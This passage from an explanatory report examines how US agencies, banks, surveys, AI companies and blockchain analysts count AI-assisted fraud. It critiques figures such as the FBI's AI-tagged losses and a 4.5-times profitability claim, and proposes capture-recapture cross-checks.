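IC3 records can also change after publication, and such revisions can affect a trend. The FTC, for example, first put reported fraud losses for 2024 at $12.5 billion and later at about $12.8 billion. Its 2025 figure of $15.9 billion is 27% higher than the first number and 24% higher than the second. The same problem could arise with the FBI's AI figures for 2026 unless the FBI says whether it has revised those for 2025.

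The AI loss total is sensitive to a few large losses, even though it covers 22,364 complaints. The people in the AP and FRONTLINE interviews had each lost between several thousand dollars and $4 million. Ten more complaints at the top of that range would add $40 million, more than all the AI-tagged BEC losses. The total would likewise fall if a few such victims decided not to file, or described the fraud without mentioning AI.

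The FTC's database offers only a weak, partial check on the IC3's loss figures, because the FBI contributes many of its complaints to that database. Adding the two agencies' totals would therefore count some losses twice. According to AARP's *New FBI Report*, the FTC recorded $7.9 billion in losses to investment scams in 2025, fairly close to the FBI's $8.6 billion. The FBI does not give the FTC complaints filed in the name of a business, which presumably excludes much of the money lost to business email compromise (BEC) from the FTC's figures.

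The two agencies' loss totals differ much more for people aged 60 and over, who reported losses of $7.7 billion to the FBI and about $3 billion to the FTC. Missing ages probably explain a good part of this gap. About 55% of the FTC's fraud reports in 2024 gave no age, compared with roughly 22% of IC3 complaints in 2025.

### What GAO recommended, and what has happened since

In April 2025, GAO reported that the federal government had no common definition of a scam, no government-wide estimate of losses and no overall strategy against scams. It made 16 recommendations to the FBI, the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In several of them, GAO recommended that the agencies collect data more consistently, agree on a definition, each publish an estimate of the scam complaints they receive, and together estimate total losses, including unreported ones.

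At GAO's request, the FBI estimated that the IC3 had received about 589,000 scam complaints in 2023, with losses of $10.55 billion. The FBI's annual report now gives a total for "cyber-enabled fraud", which was 452,868 complaints and $17.7 billion in losses in 2025. This newer category appears to leave out phishing, which accounted for almost 300,000 complaints in 2023. That probably explains why the 2025 complaint total is almost a quarter lower than the 2023 estimate, even though losses are two thirds higher. GAO considers the new total useful but says it still isn't an estimate of scams.

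The FBI rejected GAO's recommendation to estimate total losses. It argued that the work would divert law enforcement resources, and that agencies with a statistical or consumer protection role, such as the FTC, were better placed to do it. GAO replied that it had asked the FBI to work with the other agencies, not to produce an estimate alone. The FTC pointed to its existing estimate of up to $158.3 billion in consumer fraud losses for 2023, which GAO didn't accept as a single government-wide estimate of scam losses. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said it would watch what the FBI and FTC did before deciding whether to act.

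GAO reported that all of these data recommendations were still open in July 2026. The FBI told GAO in June that it was waiting for proposed legislation on a central repository for victims' complaints before going further on shared data. It had also paused work on a national scam strategy to respond to a March 2026 executive order on cybercrime and fraud.

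## What do other ways of counting AI-assisted fraud show?

The FBI learns about AI from victims, who see only what the offender sends them. Banks see accounts and identity documents, AI companies see what their users type, and blockchain analysts see payments. Each can notice some AI use that victims miss, but each also misses some, and published totals are scarce.

### Bank reports

US banks that suspect a crime file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury Department. In a November 2024 alert, FinCEN (2024) asked them to add the key term "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" to any report about suspected deepfakes (fake or altered media made with AI). FinCEN would include reports with this term in a data analysis it was expected to release, according to American Banker's *Treasury warns banks deepfake fraud is on the rise*.

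FinCEN doesn't appear to have published that analysis, or any count of marked reports. In late June 2026, its *Financial Trend Analyses* page listed nothing on deepfakes or AI. Later findings from bank reports dealt with other crimes. FinCEN published an analysis of suspected human smuggling in August, and in October it linked about $270 million in student aid to suspicious activity, according to Appel's *Bank reports help FinCEN identify $270M in possible student aid schemes* (2026). The key term still seems to be in use, because FinCEN's *Dating or Defrauding* (2026) refers institutions to the deepfake alert for filing instructions.

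FinCEN took three years to publish an analysis of the reports that followed its September 2023 alert about cryptocurrency investment scams. At that pace, a deepfake analysis would come out in late 2027, so the lack of a count doesn't mean that banks marked few reports.

FinCEN's cryptocurrency analysis suggests what a deepfake count could and couldn't measure. It covered 33,904 reports filed between September 2023 and December 2025, involving about $12.7 billion in "financial activity tied to suspected" scams. The Record described that amount as stolen from Americans, but banks report suspicions, and two banks may report the same money if it passes through both. The Record also notes that an institution typically sees only one phase of a scam.

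Banks evidently miss a lot of fraud too. FinCEN's total averages about $460 million a month, while complainants reported about $600 million a month in cryptocurrency investment losses to the IC3 in 2025. This comparison is rough because the periods and definitions differ.

The two sources would probably pick up different deepfake crimes. The FinCEN alert says the schemes often use forged identity documents to get past a bank's identity checks. The bank is deceived, and there may be no individual victim to file a complaint. But if a father wires $9,000 after hearing a clone of his daughter's voice, the bank sees a real customer making an ordinary transfer. It would learn about the voice only if he mentioned it.

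The key term also covers only deepfake media. Even if a bank knew that a romance scammer had written every message with ChatGPT, it would have no reason to use the term. Staff can wrongly suspect AI when someone edited a document in ordinary software, or they can forget to add the term. They have many opportunities to forget, since institutions filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2024, or about 12,870 a day, according to FinCEN (2025).

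### Other complaint systems

The *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024* breaks down complaints to the FTC by type of report and by state, and the FTC's annual announcement adds how the scammer made contact, such as by email or phone. Neither separates calls with a cloned voice from other calls, or shows whether FTC staff mark complaints about AI for their own use.

The FTC can track a type of fraud closely when victims know what happened to them. According to the FTC, reports of job and employment agency scams tripled between 2020 and 2024, and reported losses rose from $90 million to $501 million. Someone who paid a fee for a job that didn't exist can report a job scam but can't easily tell whether a chatbot wrote the offer.

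In March 2024, PYMNTS's *FTC Sees Jump in AI-Related Scams on Social Media* described a Bloomberg News report on an FTC document obtained through a freedom of information request. Over the previous year, the FTC had seen a sharp rise in complaints about ads that used AI or claimed to. At least a third of the complaints concerned ads on social media. This grouping has the same weakness as the FBI's tag, because it combines fake celebrity videos with ads for AI trading bots that don't exist.

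Police forces abroad could count AI-assisted fraud more accurately if they classified cases after an investigation. An officer who has the scammer's computer can look for voice-cloning software, although the count would then depend on how many cases the police solve. INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) quotes losses of about $3.5 billion from the City of London Police and about $721 million from the Singapore Police Force, but both figures cover fraud of all kinds and don't show how much of it involved AI.

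INTERPOL also says its member countries have reported more AI-assisted identity fraud and more AI-generated images in sextortion cases, but it gives no numbers for either. The best-known increase it reports, a 54% rise in fraud-related police notices and alerts between 2024 and 2025, does not measure AI use. INTERPOL selected the notices by offence codes for financial and commercial fraud, which are the same whatever tools the offender used.

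### Surveys

A survey can reach victims who never filed a complaint. In Gallup's survey, 12% of respondents from affected households said their costliest scam included AI or a deepfake. The survey is the closest thing to a population estimate of AI scams in the United States, but it depends on what respondents noticed.

Gallup's 12% estimate also depends on few people, about 57 of 472 respondents. With the survey's margin of error, the true share could be from 7% to 17%. A loss estimate would be even less certain. If one of those 57 households had lost $1 million and the others $1,000 each, the average loss would be about $18,500 with that household and $1,000 without it.

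The wording of a question can also make a survey useless for counting fraud. INTERPOL cites a World Economic Forum survey in which 73% of business leaders said that cyber-enabled fraud had affected them or someone in their network in 2025. One well-connected victim could account for dozens of those answers. A question about AI scams among friends and colleagues would have the same problem, and respondents would probably know less than the victims about whether the scammer used AI.

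### Accounts that AI companies ban

An AI company that examines its users' conversations can find the translations and polished drafts that scammers made with its product, which victims have no way of recognising as AI-assisted. But the company has to guess which users are scammers, and that is hard when the messages are friendly, as Gressel and colleagues found when they tested moderation tools.

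The number of banned accounts is a poor guide to the amount of fraud, because one scam worker may open ten accounts and a team may share one. The total can rise because a company searches harder for abuse or because banned users come back under new names. A ban also doesn't show that anyone lost money, and the company usually can't see the payments. The count leaves out scammers who run a freely downloadable model on their own computers.

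Company reports are more useful for showing what offenders have managed to do. INTERPOL says AI agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks with little supervision, can now run a fraud from start to finish. As an example, it cites a threat report that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published in August 2025. The steps INTERPOL lists include breaking into computer systems, choosing valuable data and calculating a ransom. This is extortion after a hack, unlike the investment scams that make up most of the FBI's AI-tagged losses. An example can't show how common either is.

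### Payments to scammers

Most cryptocurrency transactions appear in a public ledger, so an analyst who knows which wallets belong to a scammer can add up the payments without hearing from any victim. Chainalysis, which sells this kind of analysis to governments and businesses, has used it to compare scams with and without signs of AI. Its head of cyber threat intelligence presented the results to a US Senate committee in January 2026 (Burns Koven, 2026, *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*).

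Chainalysis identified at least $14 billion in payments to cryptocurrency scams worldwide in 2025 and expected the total to pass $17 billion as it found more of the scammers' wallets. Those figures cover all cryptocurrency scams, whether or not they used AI. To identify the ones that did, Chainalysis looked for scams with links on the blockchain to Chinese vendors, many of them on the messaging service Telegram, that sell face-swapping software, deepfake tools and language models.

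| | Scams with visible links to AI vendors | Other scams | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average revenue per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median daily revenue | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

Burns Koven takes the results as a sign that AI lets scammers handle more victims at once and makes the larger scams more persuasive. The figures fit the first explanation better. Daily revenue divided by daily transfers is about $138 per transfer for the AI-linked scams and $133 for the others. This is a crude calculation because it divides a median by an average, but it gives little reason to think that victims of the AI-linked scams sent more money each time.

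A bigger problem is that large operations have more money to spend on tools. According to the same testimony, scams using phishing kits (ready-made fake websites and messages) are 688 times "more effective in dollar terms" than regular scams, and those buying social media accounts in bulk are 238 times more effective. A phishing kit is unlikely to multiply a small scammer's income by 688. The buyers were probably much bigger already, and the same could be true of those who bought AI.

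The comparison group also includes scams that use AI. Burns Koven acknowledges that many scammers buy AI tools through traditional payment channels, which Chainalysis can't see. A scam compound whose workers use a ChatGPT subscription paid for by card could be counted among the "other scams". If AI does raise revenue, this misclassification makes the gap look too small, while the greater buying power of large operations makes it look too big. The testimony doesn't give enough information to tell which effect is larger.

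Since blockchain payments have dates, Chainalysis could compare a scam operation before and after its first payment to an AI vendor. It could then check whether similar operations that didn't buy from one grew just as fast. Even then, AI might not be the cause of any difference, because scammers may buy it when they decide to expand.

Chainalysis's averages come from different operations, but The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* describes them as "the same operation reaching more people and converting more of them". The article also argues that AI has removed the need for trained staff, which used to limit how many people a network could target. But scam-compound insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers still cost less than access to the models.

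Another finding in the testimony supports the insiders. Since about 2022, payments to romance-baiting scams have dropped noticeably during the seven-day Chinese New Year holiday. Burns Koven uses the drop as evidence that people in East and Southeast Asia play an important part in these scams. It also suggests that the scams still need people, since a chatbot could work through the holiday. However, money launderers taking the week off might produce the same pattern. If the drop shrinks over the next few years, that would be a sign of automation, and one that doesn't depend on victims noticing AI.

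### How revenue became profit

INTERPOL's 2026 assessment contains probably the most quotable number about AI and fraud, that AI-enabled schemes are 4.5 times more profitable than others. A footnote traces it to a Chainalysis post of 13 January, the day before Burns Koven's testimony. The claim became broader and more certain as it moved away from the data:

| Source | What is 4.5 times higher | For which frauds |
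|---|---|---|
| Burns Koven's testimony | Average revenue | Cryptocurrency scams with visible links to Chinese AI vendors |
| INTERPOL's assessment | "Estimated" profitability | AI-enabled financial fraud |
| INTERPOL's press release | Profitability | AI-enhanced fraud |

The press release, from INTERPOL (2026), lists the figure first among its key findings, with no mention of cryptocurrency or of an estimate.

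The ratio between the two groups is the same for profit as for revenue only if both spend the same share of their revenue. The testimony includes no spending figures, so this example uses hypothetical ones. Suppose the AI-linked operations spend half of their $3.2 million on staff, software and money laundering, while the others spend a fifth of their $719,000. The profits are then $1.6 million and about $575,000, a ratio of 2.8, compared with about 4.5 for revenue.

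INTERPOL uses the ratio to support its forecast that AI-enabled schemes are very likely to expand because they are so profitable. The schemes may well expand, but a comparison between large and small cryptocurrency scams is weak evidence for that.

Chainalysis's $14 billion total covers all cryptocurrency scams worldwide, with or without AI, but it has also been misreported as a total for AI fraud. *AI-Driven Impersonation Scams Cause Record Crypto Losses in 2025* (2026) is an entry in the AI incident database of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Its AI-generated summary attributes the whole $14 billion to impersonation scams that used AI tools such as deepfake voices and face-swapping. The database warns that its entries don't represent the OECD's official views. A reader who believed this one would think AI fraud in cryptocurrency alone was nearly 16 times the FBI's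 $893 million, and might conclude that American victims overlook almost all of it.

### Which measures can check each other?

| Measure | Who identifies the AI | What it counts | Latest figure | Main errors and blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC3's AI tag | The complainant | Complaints that refer to AI | 22,364 complaints, $893 million (2025) | Unnoticed AI, false mentions, unreported fraud |
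| FinCEN's key term | Bank staff | Reports of suspected deepfakes | No count found | AI-written text, cloned voices the bank never hears |
| FTC complaints | The consumer | Complaints about ads that used or advertised AI | A "sharp rise" (March 2024) | Combines AI as a tool with AI as bait |
| Foreign police totals quoted by INTERPOL | Nobody | All fraud | $3.5 billion (City of London Police), $721 million (Singapore) | No separate figure for AI |
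| Gallup's survey | Someone in the victim's household | Costliest scams that included AI | 12% of affected respondents | Unnoticed AI, guesses, small sample |
| AI companies' bans | The company | Accounts | Varies by company, no measure of losses | Undetected scammers, other companies' models |
| Chainalysis's comparison | Analysts, from links to vendors | Scams linked to Chinese AI vendors | $3.2 million per operation, against $719,000 for others | AI bought by card, larger operations buying more tools |

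INTERPOL's profitability figure has no row because it is Chainalysis's comparison under another name.

Adding the measures together would count some frauds more than once. A woman who sends cryptocurrency to a scammer using a face-swapped video could file a complaint with the IC3, report the fraud in a Gallup survey, and appear in both a bank's report and Chainalysis's data. Ranking the measures by size wouldn't make sense either, because they cover different countries and periods, and some count bank reports while others count households or scam operations.

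Some of the numbers are also based on each other. The FBI passes complaints to the FTC, and INTERPOL uses the IC3's 2024 total as its US figure. The Consumer Federation of America's $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud also comes from the FBI's figure. According to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), a summary of the federation's update, AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion". That amount was already part of the federation's $148.2 billion estimate, which the federation calculated from an IC3 total that included the AI-tagged losses.

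A useful check requires two sets of reports that cover some of the same frauds but come from people who identified AI use separately. IC3 complaints and bank reports are a good pair because both can include the account that received the money. Researchers with access to both could use that account to match a sample of frauds, then see which ones the victim, the bank or both had linked to AI.

Suppose that victims mention AI in 300 of these frauds, banks use the deepfake term in 200, and 30 frauds are in both groups. Victims then mentioned AI in 30 of the banks' 200 cases, or 15%. If the same share holds for all deepfake cases in the sample, there are 300 / 0.15 = 2,000 such cases. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches.

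The estimate depends on its assumptions. If 100 of the victims' 300 mentions are about fake AI trading bots, only 200 are about AI-assisted fraud. The overlap is still 30 of the banks' 200 cases, so the share stays at 15% and the estimate drops to 200 / 0.15, or about 1,333. If both victims and banks notice mainly crude deepfakes, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. The method can't count AI-written messages at all if neither victims nor banks ever notice them.

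Seized scam-centre files would help with those messages. Police who raid a compound may find chat logs, AI accounts and lists of victims. By matching the victims to IC3 complaints, the FBI could see how often victims mention AI when the offender is known to have used it, and how often they mention it when the files contain no sign of it. These are the rates s and f needed to correct for misclassified complaints. The results would apply most directly to compounds like the ones raided, which may not be typical.

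AI companies and blockchain analysts could also combine their records. A scammer who asks a chatbot to translate payment instructions may paste in a wallet address. The company would know the scammer used AI, and Chainalysis could trace how much the wallet received. Together they could estimate how much money went to some of the scammers whose AI use victims can't see, but not how much those scammers would have taken without AI.
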